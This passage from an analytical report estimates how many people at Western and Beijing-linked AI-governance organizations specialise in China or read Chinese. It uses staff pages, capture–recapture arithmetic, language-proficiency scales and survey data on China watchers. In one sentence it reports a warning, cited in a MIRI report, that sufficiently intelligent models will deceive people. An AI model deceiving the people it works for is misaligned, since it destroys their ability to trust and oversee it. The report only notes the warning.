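Some of GovAI's China expertise seems to have moved elsewhere. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote much of its early work on China, is now a professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board, which the count excludes. China Focus' essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes several other moves from GovAI, including Helen Toner's to CSET and Fynn Heide's to the Safe AI Forum, which he co-founded. A sample that made sense in 2021 could therefore miss more of the field's China specialists in 2026, even if their total number had grown.

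### The teams that work on China

IAPS has the clearest China team among the Western AI-risk organizations. The listed topics of its International Strategy group are US–China competition on AI and the ability of governments around the world to manage AI. Karson Elmgren, who previously worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI, "focuses particularly on China", according to his IAPS biography. The biography also lists a bachelor's degree in Chinese, which the shorter biography discussed earlier leaves out.

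Oliver Guest was an uncertain case when the only evidence was the name of his team. He counts as China-focused because another version of his IAPS biography describes work only on China's international engagement and technology policy. Clarissa Koh remains an uncertain case because IAPS lists China as one of her two current subjects. She came to IAPS from the Singapore government, where she worked on international relations, trade and AI policy.

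Renan Araujo leads IAPS's work on international governance. His biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists three subjects: US–China relations, the role of middle powers, and the design of institutions such as AI safety institutes. He probably spends less than half his time on China, but the biography doesn't show how he divides it, so he also goes in the uncertain column.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a China sub-group, but no employee clearly belongs to it. The sub-group aims to explain China's AI industry and regulation, compare Chinese and Western policies, and bring people from both sides together for talks, according to the initiative's *China AI Governance*. The initiative considers research on these subjects "scarce".

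The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's April 2026 list has 71 entries for 61 people, since some names appear under several headings. The last seven (Kayla Blomquist, Sihao Huang, Kwan Yee Ng, Saad Siddiqui, Elisabeth Siegel, Scott Singer and George Yin) are probably the China group, because they form their own alphabetical run and most have other known connections to China work. All seven are affiliates, including four doctoral affiliates.

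The same seven names appear at the end of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page from November 2025, which listed only 32 people. They made up 22% of the list then and 11% five months later. Part of the drop comes from a change in what the page covered, since the later version includes some core staff missing from the earlier one. The drop therefore doesn't mean that interest in China halved.

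The US-based Safe AI Forum had held five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists by early 2026, according to China Focus. In March 2026, its researchers also met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced AI. Emmie Hine clearly counts as China-focused, since her ChinaFile biography describes research on "the Chinese AI governance ecosystem" and a fortnightly bulletin about it. Siddiqui supports the dialogues, but he may not spend most of his time on China. Most people would call both of them China specialists.

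The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that funds work on AI risk and campaigns on AI policy, supports China work through doctoral fellowships. Its *People group* page for US–China AI governance fellows has three entries, all dated January 2026: Ruofei Wang, John Ferguson and Blomquist. The base case excludes them because they are students with grants, not employees of the institute.

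Blomquist also helps run the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies risks from US–China rivalry generally and so belongs with the organizations that cover several subjects. Its fellows often have other commitments. According to Tech Policy Press, Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung is a fellow at the lab, a master's student, a research associate at an Oxford AI policy group, a researcher at a security institute in Verona and an outside analyst for the OECD. Another fellow, Shannon Hong, was studying for an MBA, and her biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives her subject as international AI governance and mentions China only in the lab's name.

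Carnegie's publications on AI in China come mainly from Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who both clearly count as China-focused staff. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how Chinese policy has moved between tighter control and faster growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders thought the country's technology and economy were.

This count badly underrepresents RAND and CSET. When Sihao Huang discussed Chinese AI and American chip controls on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host introduced him as a RAND fellow working on semiconductor policy. He is an uncertain case, and he may have left RAND since then. GovAI's page lists Toner, CSET's interim executive director, as a board member but gives no subject area. Given CSET's work on Chinese AI, the count of zero China specialists there must be wrong.

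The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance appears in the search only as a client of Julia Chen, the independent consultant discussed earlier, who wrote an introduction to open AI models for the institute in 2026. That doesn't show that the institute employs anyone who works on China.

Concordia AI is the main Beijing-linked organization. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published 12 posts between late May and the end of October 2026. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight posts with named authors, and Erik Lindblad co-wrote five of them. The posts covered Chinese regulation, talks between China and the United States, and the safety of Chinese open models, so both authors clearly count as China-focused.

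Other Concordia staff are harder to classify. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior program manager, works with the United Nations and international summits and also publishes research on AI safety in China, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography. Jason Zhou promotes international cooperation on AI safety, according to DigiChina. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and people who only build those tests would not count as China-focused.

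### The organization-by-organization count

The table shows the people found at each organization. "Main focus on China" covers people whose biography, job title or steady run of publications shows that focus. "Unclear" covers people for whom China is one of several subjects, and people who belong to a China group but have no description of their own work. The last column includes people with another stated subject and people with no stated subject.

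An asterisk marks organizations whose people were counted from individual biographies and bylines instead of a staff list. Those totals are not staff sizes, so shares calculated from them would be meaningless. People with several affiliations appear in several rows.

| Organization | Date of page | People | Main focus on China | Unclear | No China focus stated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GovAI, staff | Nov 2026 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
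| GovAI, affiliates | Nov 2026 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Partnership on AI, staff | Nov 2026 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, all posts | Apr 2026 | 61 | 2 | 8 | 51 |
| IAPS, staff* | Undated | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| IAPS, short-term fellows | 2026 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Safe AI Forum* | Undated | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute, US–China fellows | Jan 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
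| MATS* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Western AI-risk organizations* | | *218* | *9* | *15* | *194* |
| Carnegie* | 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab* | Undated | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| RAND* | Undated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CSET* | Nov 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Mixed think tanks and university groups* | | *8* | *3* | *4* | *1* |
| Concordia AI* | 2025–2026 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| *Beijing-linked organizations* | | *5* | *2* | *3* | *0* |

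The MATS entry is Kristy Loke, the research fellow mentioned earlier who studies Chinese AI governance. The table has 14 entries for people with a clear focus on China and 22 for uncertain cases. These 36 entries cover only 26 people. Blomquist has three entries, at the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Future of Life Institute.

The total is much smaller when each person is counted once, under their employer if they have one. The next table shows the running total as each group is added.

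| Group added | Clear cases added | Unclear cases added | Running total, clear only | Running total with unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees of Western AI-risk organizations | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Fellows and affiliates of those organizations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Mixed think tanks and university groups | 3 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Beijing-linked organizations | 2 | 3 | 11 | 26 |

Elmgren, Guest and Hine are the clear cases in the first row, while Wu, Koh, Araujo and Siddiqui are uncertain. The base-case count is therefore three to seven named people, far below the 30 that a 5% share of 600 non-technical staff would give.

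Most of that gap comes from organizations the count didn't cover. GovAI and the Partnership on AI have 91 staff, and IAPS, the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford initiative might add another 60. That leaves about 450 non-technical staff elsewhere, including those at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. Multiplying the three to seven people by four to account for those staff would be a mistake, because a search for China specialists finds the organizations with China teams first.

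The 91 staff at GovAI and the Partnership may be a better guide to the rest of the field. One of them, Wu, might be China-focused, which would make the share about 1%. If the share among the other 450 people is between 1% and 3%, they include roughly 5 to 14 China specialists, and the base-case total is between 8 and 21. The 3% figure is a guess that allows for specialists whose job titles don't mention China. A total of 30 is also possible, since the Wilson interval for one person in 91 runs from 0.2% to 6%.

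### People with several affiliations

A count of employees has to assign each person to one organization, and some choices are arbitrary. Singer is listed under Carnegie because he publishes his main work on China there, although he is also a doctoral affiliate at Oxford. Ng is listed under Concordia AI for the same reason. Listing people like them under Oxford instead would raise the total for Western AI-risk organizations without adding anyone to the field.

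Besides his roles at Concordia AI and GovAI, Tse was once a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore government conference. If he held the GovAI and Partnership roles in October 2021, he could have been on both lists that 80,000 Hours used.

The same few names also recur in joint research. Singer and colleagues published their study of China's AI safety institute in June 2025, and Singer and Sheehan published their paper a month later. Those two papers have five author credits but only four authors. According to IAPS, Araujo and Guest, both of IAPS, were among the co-authors of a paper on AI evaluations that the Oxford initiative published. Adding up author lists to estimate the number of China specialists would count several of these people two or three times.

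Old web pages cause a different kind of double counting. CSET still has a page for Elmgren that says he "was" an analyst there but describes his work in the present tense. DigiChina still lists Ding at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed. Sources can also conflict on whether an affiliation is current. China Focus calls Tse a former GovAI affiliate, but GovAI's list from November 2026 still includes him.

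### Short-term fellows and occasional authors

The 28 fellows in IAPS's 2026 fellowship are the only large group here in which everyone has a descriptive biography. No biography gives China as the fellow's main focus, though two come close. Ethan Chiu manages research on China and Taiwan at the Council on Foreign Relations and used to work for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, but the biography puts semiconductor supply chains first. Calvin Duff, a former British vice consul in Hong Kong, spent a GovAI fellowship studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI.

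None of the 28 people is a clear case, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 12%. Counting Chiu and Duff raises the share to 7%. The fellows are weak evidence about permanent staff, because IAPS chose people from the military, government, law and computer science, many of whom already have jobs elsewhere. They may also leave the field when the fellowship ends.

If fellows are counted, the total depends on the month of the count. If an organization hosts three groups of ten fellows a year, each for four months, and one fellow in each group works on China, adding up the year's announcements gives 30 fellows and three China specialists. Only ten fellows and one China specialist are there at any one time. The base case leaves fellows out partly for this reason. Duff's GovAI fellowship, for example, had already ended, and his name is not on GovAI's November list.

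People who only occasionally write about China take less care to classify. Oscar Delaney of IAPS has written about the race between American and Chinese AI companies, but The Cipher Brief's biography of him lists his subject as the effects of advanced AI on national security, so he goes in the last column.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is another example. MIRI is an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI. The report collects evidence that Chinese officials and scientists take the danger seriously, including a warning from the computer scientist Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. One report can take anywhere from a couple of weeks to months, so writing one isn't enough to make someone China-focused. Three or four publications on China in a year, with little on anything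 else, would be much better evidence.

### People the staff lists miss

Some China specialists are listed under job titles that don't show their subject. The Oxford initiative lists Naima Green-Riley as a visiting fellow, outside its apparent China group. But *Analyzing China's Domestic and Foreign Policies* (Biberman, Carothers and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the Wilson Center's China fellowship, includes an essay by her. The table therefore counts her as unclear. Without that collection, she would have gone in the last column.

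Others appear on neither of the Oxford initiative's lists. DigiChina describes Malou van Draanen Glismann as a graduate student who focuses on AI governance and Chinese technology policy and works as a research assistant at the initiative. Wei's GovAI biography also mentions an affiliation with it. The pages may have been written at different times, or the initiative may not list everyone.

Adding Chen, the independent consultant, would raise the number of clear cases across all groups from 11 to 12.

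Staff lists can also lead to overcounting, especially in China. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, a Beijing institute directed by the scientist Yi Zeng, lists several research fellows from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on its *Team* page, along with five collaborating fellows at universities in Europe, Britain and South Africa. Counting everyone on the page would include European philosophers who may have no special knowledge of China. One of the collaborating fellows, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, is also on GovAI's board.

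### Estimating the undercount from two lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many people are missing from a count. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch a batch, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

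For China specialists, the two catches are two lists of names. The first could come from staff pages and the second from authors and conference speakers. Call the number of names on the first list *n*₁, the number on the second *n*₂ and the number on both *m*. If being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the first list's share of the whole population:

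*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of China specialists, including those on neither list. Rearranging gives *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*. This simple formula tends to give answers that are too high when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when there is none. The Chapman formula corrects most of that by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

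In an invented example, 40 people are named on staff pages, 30 are listed as authors or speakers, and 20 are on both lists. The two lists contain 50 different people (40 + 30 − 20). Using the formula, the estimate is 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or about 60 people in total, so about ten are on neither list.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap: it rises to 78 if the lists share 15 names instead of 20, and falls to 48 if they share 25. With 20 shared names, the standard error is about five people, so the 95% range is roughly 50 to 70 even if all the assumptions hold.

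Matching names is therefore important. Chinese names may appear in either order, and some people use an English first name in one place and a Chinese one in another. Failing to match two entries for the same person makes *m* too low and the estimate too high. A person leaving the field between the dates of the two lists has the same effect. Both lists also need the same definition of China-focused, or the method will estimate the size of the wrong population.

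The most serious problem is that some people are more likely than others to appear on every list. A senior researcher at Carnegie has a staff page, publishes papers and gets invited to conferences, while a junior analyst at an AI company may not appear publicly in any of these ways. Two lists that favor the same prominent people will overlap heavily even if they miss many others, so the formula will underestimate the total.

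Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 China specialists. Fifty are prominent and have an 80% chance of being on each list. The other 50 have a 20% chance. On average, each list then has 50 names, 40 from the prominent group and 10 from the other. The lists share 34 names on average, 32 from the prominent group (80% of 80% of 50) and two from the other (20% of 20% of 50). With *n*₁ and *n*₂ at 50 and *m* at 34, the formula gives 51 × 51 / 35 − 1, or about 73. This estimate is more than a quarter too low, even though each list is random within each group.

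Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. Staff pages leave out independent consultants, who may have more reason to publish and speak to find clients. If many people on the second list are consultants, the overlap will be small, which inflates the estimate. Prominence probably has the larger effect in this field, since most specialists are employed by organizations.

The formula can be tried on a small real example using the names in the table. The Oxford initiative's apparent China group has seven people, and the other organizations supply 23 clear or uncertain cases, with five people on both lists. The two lists contain 25 different people, and the formula gives an estimated total of 8 × 24 / 6 − 1, or 31. This estimate can't be compared with the base case because it covers the table's broadest group, which includes Concordia AI, Carnegie and the uncertain cases.

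Thirty-one is probably too low, because affiliates usually have jobs elsewhere, so the Oxford group almost certainly overlaps with the other organizations. The search also included some people because their names were on the Oxford list. A better second list would use a source that doesn't require a post at a known institute, such as the credits on translations of Chinese AI documents. But translators who publish under their own names, like people on staff lists, are easier to find than analysts whose work stays inside a company or government.

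## Estimating how many staff read Chinese

Western AI-risk organizations probably employ about 115 people who read Chinese, but the number could be anywhere from 40 to 470. Perhaps 20 of them read it for their jobs. These figures are based mostly on assumed percentages, because nobody seems to have asked the field's staff which languages they read.

Staff who read Chinese are harder to count than China specialists, because people who don't work on China have little reason to mention the language in their biographies. Native speakers often don't think to list any languages.

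Some people may also prefer not to mention that they read Chinese. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. According to The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they aren't corporate spies.

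### What biographies show about reading

Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and Shaun Ee all mention Mandarin in their biographies, but only Sheehan, in *About Matt*, says he reads it. He also lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016. Singer held a fellowship at the International Chinese Language Program in Taipei, according to his biography on the website Just Security, so he almost certainly reads Chinese well. Ee's master's degree from Peking University is weaker evidence, because the university teaches some master's programs in English and his Federation of American Scientists biography doesn't give the language of his.

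A count that required an explicit statement about reading would include only Sheehan. One that accepted any mention of Mandarin would include all three.

### The level a reader needs

The Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) scale, which US government agencies use to grade language skills, suits this estimate because it rates reading separately from speaking. It runs from 0 (no ability) to 5 (the ability of a highly educated native reader). At level 2, people can usually understand the main ideas of real texts on familiar subjects. At level 3, they can usually understand everything in a major daily newspaper and "read between the lines" of an opinion piece.

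Reading a Chinese policy document requires about level 3 proficiency. For example, the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the reader has to tell from context whether a passage is about accidents or attacks. Someone at level 2 would recognize the word but might choose the wrong meaning.

Technical papers can be easier for specialists because much of the meaning is in equations, code and English terms. A machine learning researcher at level 2+ (between 2 and 3) could probably follow a paper in their own subject. A policy analyst would need level 3 and some technical knowledge. These thresholds are judgments, and the estimate uses level 3 for everyone to keep the count simple.

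Two other common scales are the European scale and the HSK, China's official test for foreign learners. Singer's C1 on the European scale corresponds roughly to ILR level 3. Native speakers have no reason to take the HSK, so a count based on HSK certificates would miss many of the best readers.

### Ranking the evidence

A reading test is the strongest evidence that someone reads Chinese. According to DLIFLC, the US military's language school, the Defense Language Proficiency Test measures reading and listening on the ILR scale, regardless of how a person learned the language. Some former soldiers and officials in the field may have taken it, but people rarely publish their scores.

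The practical substitute is to have staff rate their reading on the same scale in a survey. The *ILR Self-Assessment Guides* from DLNSEO, the Pentagon's language office, include a questionnaire that people who haven't taken a government test can use to roughly estimate their level. In the guides, reading means understanding the text, so being able to pronounce the characters aloud isn't enough.

A person's own statement, such as Sheehan's, comes next. It is less precise than a survey answer because "reads Chinese" could mean anything from level 2 to level 5. People writing their own professional biographies also have some incentive to overstate their ability.

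Published translations are also good evidence that someone reads Chinese. The *China x AI Reference List* credits Helen Toner with translating an article on Yi Zeng's views in 2019, and Kevin Wei with translating a Chinese government funding guide for CSET in 2023. If this is the Kevin Wei who works at GovAI, the translation is better evidence than his time at Tsinghua University, because the Schwarzman Scholars program there is taught in English. Older translations are better evidence than recent ones, because translators can now start from a machine translation.

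Work that relies on Chinese originals is a little weaker as evidence that its author reads Chinese. Saad Siddiqui's 2024 comparison of two versions of a proposed Chinese AI law, which is on the same list, would have been hard to write without reading Chinese. But a footnote to a Chinese source is weak evidence by itself, because the author may have relied on a co-author or a translation tool.

A degree taught in Chinese is strong evidence that someone could once read the language well. It ranks last because biographies seldom give the language of instruction and because unused reading skills fade. A degree *in* Chinese, like Karson Elmgren's, is harder to interpret because graduates of language courses reach quite different levels.

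The estimate does not treat surname, ethnicity or birthplace as evidence that someone reads Chinese. Many people with Chinese surnames grew up reading only English, and a search for Chinese surnames would miss Sheehan and Singer, who both read Chinese. People born in China may have left before they learned to read. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that has since closed, used surnames in a study of AI talent, but only to choose whom to research. It randomly sampled 69 of 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, then looked up where each had studied and worked.

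### How many American AI researchers studied in China

MacroPolo's later work provides the best data on the education of AI researchers. Its Global AI Talent Tracker followed authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough stand-in for origin. For the 2019 conference, it covered 175 randomly selected papers and their 675 authors. The Carnegie Endowment and The Economist have repeated the exercise for 2025.

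| NeurIPS year | Source | Share of researchers at US institutions with a Chinese first degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang, from MacroPolo's data | 27% |
| 2022 | KrASIA, citing the Paulson Institute | 38% |
| 2025 | The Economist | about 35% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | about 42% (inferred) |

The 2022 figure of 38% comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which attributes it to the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organization. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, found that the share had risen by four percentage points since 2022. That would bring it to 42%, but the two studies may have used slightly different baselines.

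Carnegie's figures are higher than The Economist's for the whole conference as well as for the United States. Carnegie found that 57% of all authors had taken their first degree in China, while The Economist found 51%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that Carnegie used career histories that researchers had entered themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's submissions. Carnegie could trace about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors from first degree to current job. The Economist instead took a random sample of 600 papers and looked up their almost 4,000 authors. If researchers educated in China fill in their histories more completely than others, Carnegie's share would be too high.

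Most of these researchers seem to stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

There seems to be no comparable figure for Britain, where GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute and much of Google DeepMind are based. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* repeats The Economist's worldwide results but gives no share for researchers working in Britain.

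### Why safety teams may be different

A third or more of the technical staff at AI-risk organizations would read Chinese if they resembled NeurIPS authors in America, but the resemblance probably isn't that close. Carnegie says the authors' research includes better capabilities, greater efficiency and ways to adapt and compress models, and doesn't mention safety. Many of the authors are also academics. Of the 87 people who stayed in the United States, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

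The Economist warns that the conference may not represent the field well. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, while many of America's best researchers work at companies that publish less.

The Economist found a much lower share at OpenAI, where 15% of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included people in marketing, design and leadership, which probably reduced the share. If they were a third of the list and none had a Chinese degree, the share among the rest would be about 22%. By contrast, a leaked staff list for Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of the researchers as coming from China.

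Hiring, study and visa rules could also keep down the share of staff who read Chinese. 80,000 Hours says in its guide to China-related careers that it has been told a background in China, and possibly even a visit, can exclude people from some Western government jobs. That could affect hiring at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Since 2020, Britain has also required Chinese students to pass security vetting before postgraduate study in AI. In the United States, the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B work visas, according to Stan. A nonprofit with ten staff would find that fee much harder to pay than Google would.

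Degree data can also make the estimated share too low, because it misses people who read Chinese but have no degree from a Chinese university. These can include people who finished school in Shanghai and then went to university in California, people who learned to read Chinese at school in Taiwan or Singapore, and people who studied it as a foreign language.

### The estimate by group

The calculation divides the staff of Western AI-risk organizations into China-focused staff, other non-technical staff and technical staff, and adds up the readers in each group:

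readers = sum over groups of (staff × share who read Chinese)

The staff totals come from the earlier estimates. The staff lists include 8 to 21 people focused on China, and the table uses 15 as the middle value and 30 as the high one. It counts all of them as non-technical, which is approximately right. Every percentage in the table is an assumption.

| Group | Staff: low / central / high | Assumed share who read Chinese | Readers: low / central / high |
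|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China-focused | 8 / 15 / 30 | 60% / 80% / 90% | 5 / 12 / 27 |
| Other non-technical | 392 / 585 / 870 | 2% / 4% / 8% | 8 / 23 / 70 |
| Technical | 600 / 800 / 1,500 | 4% / 10% / 25% | 24 / 80 / 375 |
| **Total** | **1,000 / 1,400 / 2,400** | | **37 / 115 / 472** |

The estimate that 80% of China-focused staff read Chinese assumes that the job would be hard without it, but that some specialists manage. There is hardly any evidence about other non-technical staff. Counting Wei as the only reader among GovAI's 26 researchers would give 4%, but others there may read Chinese without mentioning it in their biographies, and GovAI's researchers may not be typical of fundraisers or campaigners elsewhere.

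Of GPT-5 contributors, 15% have a degree from China. Halving that share, because safety teams probably recruit fewer people from China, and adding two or three points for people who learned to read Chinese without taking a degree there gives the estimate of 10% for technical staff. The high estimate of 25% assumes that safety teams are more like the NeurIPS authors.

The assumed share of technical staff who read Chinese affects the total far more than the other assumptions do. With the other assumptions at their central values, raising this share from 4% to 25% raises the total from 67 to 235. Raising the share for other non-technical staff from 2% to 8% raises the total only from 104 to 139, and the full range for China-focused staff changes it by about five people. The ends of the table's range are unlikely because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction, so a total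 between 65 and 235 is more plausible.

In the central case, 12 of the 15 China-focused staff are among the 115 staff who read Chinese, so 118 people read Chinese, work on China or do both.

### Readers who never use Chinese at work

Technical staff make up about 70% of the readers in the central estimate, but most of them probably never need Chinese at work. Their code, meetings and papers are in English. Much of China's AI research is in English too, including everything at NeurIPS, where half the authors in The Economist's sample took their first degree in China. Chinese regulations, speeches and newspaper debates are less likely to have a good English version, but few engineers need to read them.

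Estimating how many people read Chinese for work requires further assumptions. If all of the China-focused readers do, along with 25% of the other non-technical readers and 5% of the technical ones, the total is 22 people (12 + 6 + 4). The low estimate is six people, using the low numbers of readers and shares of 10% for other non-technical readers and 2% for technical ones. The high estimate is about 100, using the high numbers of readers and shares of 50% and 10%.

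The field can currently rely on the 22 people to follow Chinese sources in the original. The other 93 could help in an emergency, such as by checking a disputed sentence in a Chinese company's safety policy, if their colleagues know whom to ask, but they couldn't easily replace a China analyst. The *China x AI Reference List* includes a warning that Chinese AI policy is hard to understand deeply even for people who know the language and have lived in China.

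### What machine translation changes

People who can't read Chinese once had to wait for someone to translate a document, but good machine translation now gives them an English version in seconds. The number of Chinese readers therefore understates how many people can use Chinese sources. It is closer to a measure of how many can check a translation, search in Chinese for documents that nobody has pointed out to them, and notice unusual wording.

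The Lowy Institute's *Lost in translation*, an article about Australian intelligence, argues that AI makes people who read Chinese more valuable. Chinese state media publish far more than analysts can read, so agencies need AI to pick out what matters, but they also need Mandarin readers to check what it picks. Analysts who can't read Chinese depend on similar tools and see similar summaries, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and agreement among several of them may be little more reliable than one analyst's judgment.

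The article's example is a diplomatic phrase that translates as "both sides should meet each other halfway". According to the article, when Chinese officials used it during the 2020–22 freeze in relations with Australia, they meant that Australia was at fault and had to change course, even though the phrase appears to share responsibility equally.

The article also cites a study by Sabine Mokry, who compared 91 Chinese foreign policy statements with their official English translations. Where the two differed in substance, the Chinese version signaled more "illegitimate ambitions" in 70% of cases. This is evidence against relying on a government's own translations, but machine translation of the Chinese originals might have revealed some of those differences.

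Neither example tests a current AI model. A good model may well explain the diplomatic phrase if asked, but someone who sees only a smooth English translation is less likely to ask. In the AI-risk field, the gap between people who read Chinese and those who don't has probably narrowed for routine policy news but stayed wide for documents where a single phrase matters.

Machine translation also complicates the count. A fluent reader may skim ten machine-translated documents in English and open the Chinese original of only one, while someone who cannot read Chinese may truthfully say that they use Chinese sources every week. A survey therefore has to ask whether staff can read Chinese without a translation tool.

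### The survey that would settle it

A fairly small survey could replace most of these assumptions. Suppose the field has 1,400 staff and a random sample of 300 answer. If 10% of them read Chinese, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 100 to 180 Chinese readers across the field.

The larger danger is that people who read Chinese would be more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues, a true share of 8% would appear as 15%. Adding the questions to a general survey of the field would reduce that problem, because people wouldn't choose whether to respond based on their interest in China. The survey should be anonymous and should not ask about nationality, ethnicity or birthplace. Those details aren't necessary for the count, and asking for them might put off the people who are most important to reach.

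Four questions to employees would be enough:

1. Is your work mainly technical research, governance and policy, or something else?
2. Do you spend more than half of your working time on China?
3. Without a translation tool, how much can you usually understand of a Chinese newspaper article or policy document: little or nothing, the main ideas if you know the subject, or everything, including what the writer implies?
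4. In the past three months, how often have you read Chinese documents in the original for your job: never, less than once a month, monthly, or weekly?

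## How large the general China-watching community is

People who analyze contemporary China for a living are usually called China watchers, whether they work in a university, think tank, newsroom, company or government. Most of them work outside AI-risk organizations.

There seems to be no full count of China watchers. The best list, which covers experts on Chinese politics worldwide, had 2,200 names in March 2024 and more than 2,500 by August 2026. About 660 of the 2,200 worked in the United States. A much rougher estimate from 2022 gives 700 people researching China outside the US government, but its parts add up to only 439. The American community probably numbers in the thousands if it includes diplomats, intelligence analysts and people in business, though that figure is only an impression.

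### A list that experts made by naming each other

Keller, Dornschneider-Elkink and Tung (2025), in *China Watchers*, built their list by snowball sampling, in which members of a group name other members. They chose 43 experts to start with and asked each one, first by post and then by email, to name 10 to 20 other experts on contemporary Chinese politics. A research assistant looked up the contact details and career of everyone named, and the team sent those people the same request.

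The team sent the first letters in June 2019. By March 2024 it had collected 6,869 nominations of 2,200 people, or about three per person. Other experts had independently named 40 of the original 43 people, which suggests that the starting list was not idiosyncratic.

An earlier list of China scholars drew on authors in important English-language journals and speakers at academic conferences. This misses most people outside universities and many who don't work in English. Nomination can reach both groups, although the resulting list was still mostly academics. The table converts the published shares into numbers of people, assuming they apply to all 2,200 names.

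| | Share of the list | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Workplace** | | |
| Universities and other academic institutions | 66.1% | 1,454 |
| Think tanks | 12.9% | 284 |
| News media | 6.5% | 143 |
| Everything else, or unknown | 14.5% | 319 |
| **Location** | | |
| United States | 30.1% | 662 |
| Mainland China | 20.1% | 442 |
| Europe | 18.2% | 400 |
| Taiwan | 6.6% | 145 |
| Hong Kong | 5.9% | 130 |
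| Rest of Asia | 11.7% | 257 |
| Everywhere else, or unknown | 7.4% | 163 |

The 284 people at think tanks are the closest match to the governance staff of AI-risk organizations, since both groups write mainly for policymakers. Relatively few people on the list worked in government or private companies, which probably reflects who academics think of more than where China watchers work.

Keller and colleagues tried to contact 2,099 people, and 593 of them (about 28%) completed the survey. They report a response rate of 29.3% because they also count 24 people who replied only to refuse.

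People who didn't reply are still on the list, because someone else named them, but the list misses anyone whom only they would have named. Suppose three people would name a certain analyst if they answered, and each has a 28% chance of answering. The chance that none answers is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or 37%. With ten such people, it falls to about 4%. The list should therefore be nearly complete for well-known experts and much patchier for junior or isolated ones. Prominence causes the same weakness in capture–recapture.

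In mainland China, 16.5% of the people surveyed completed the survey, compared with 41.4% in Taiwan. Applying those rates to the table gives about 73 replies from the mainland and 60 from Taiwan, even though the list has three times as many people on the mainland. Experts tend to nominate people near them. China-based experts made 51% of their nominations within China, and US-based experts made 78% of theirs within the United States. A low response rate in one country therefore makes its count too low, and the true number in mainland China is probably well above 442.

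The team tried to correct for the bias toward prominent people by also asking for "dark horse" experts whom other respondents were less likely to mention. Women made up 31.5% of the answers to that question but 25.7% of the whole list. This suggests that the experts who first come to mind are not quite typical of the community.

After the fourth round of letters, less than 10% of the most-nominated experts changed from one round to the next, whether the team looked at the top 10 or the top 500. Later replies also tended to contain fewer new names. Keller and colleagues reasonably argue from this that more replies wouldn't change their main conclusions about who China watchers are. But the total number of names could still have been growing.

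The total kept growing. *The role of China and Russia experts' social networks in generating knowledge*, an August 2026 conference abstract evidently from the same project, gives a total of more than 2,500 China experts, with "more than 600" surveyed. If that means fewer than 700, the team added at least 300 names from at most about 100 new surveys, or roughly three per survey. The average up to March 2024 was 3.6. Unless the team also found names in some other way, new people were still turning up at nearly the old rate, so even 2,500 is better treated as a minimum.

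### Who gets to be an expert

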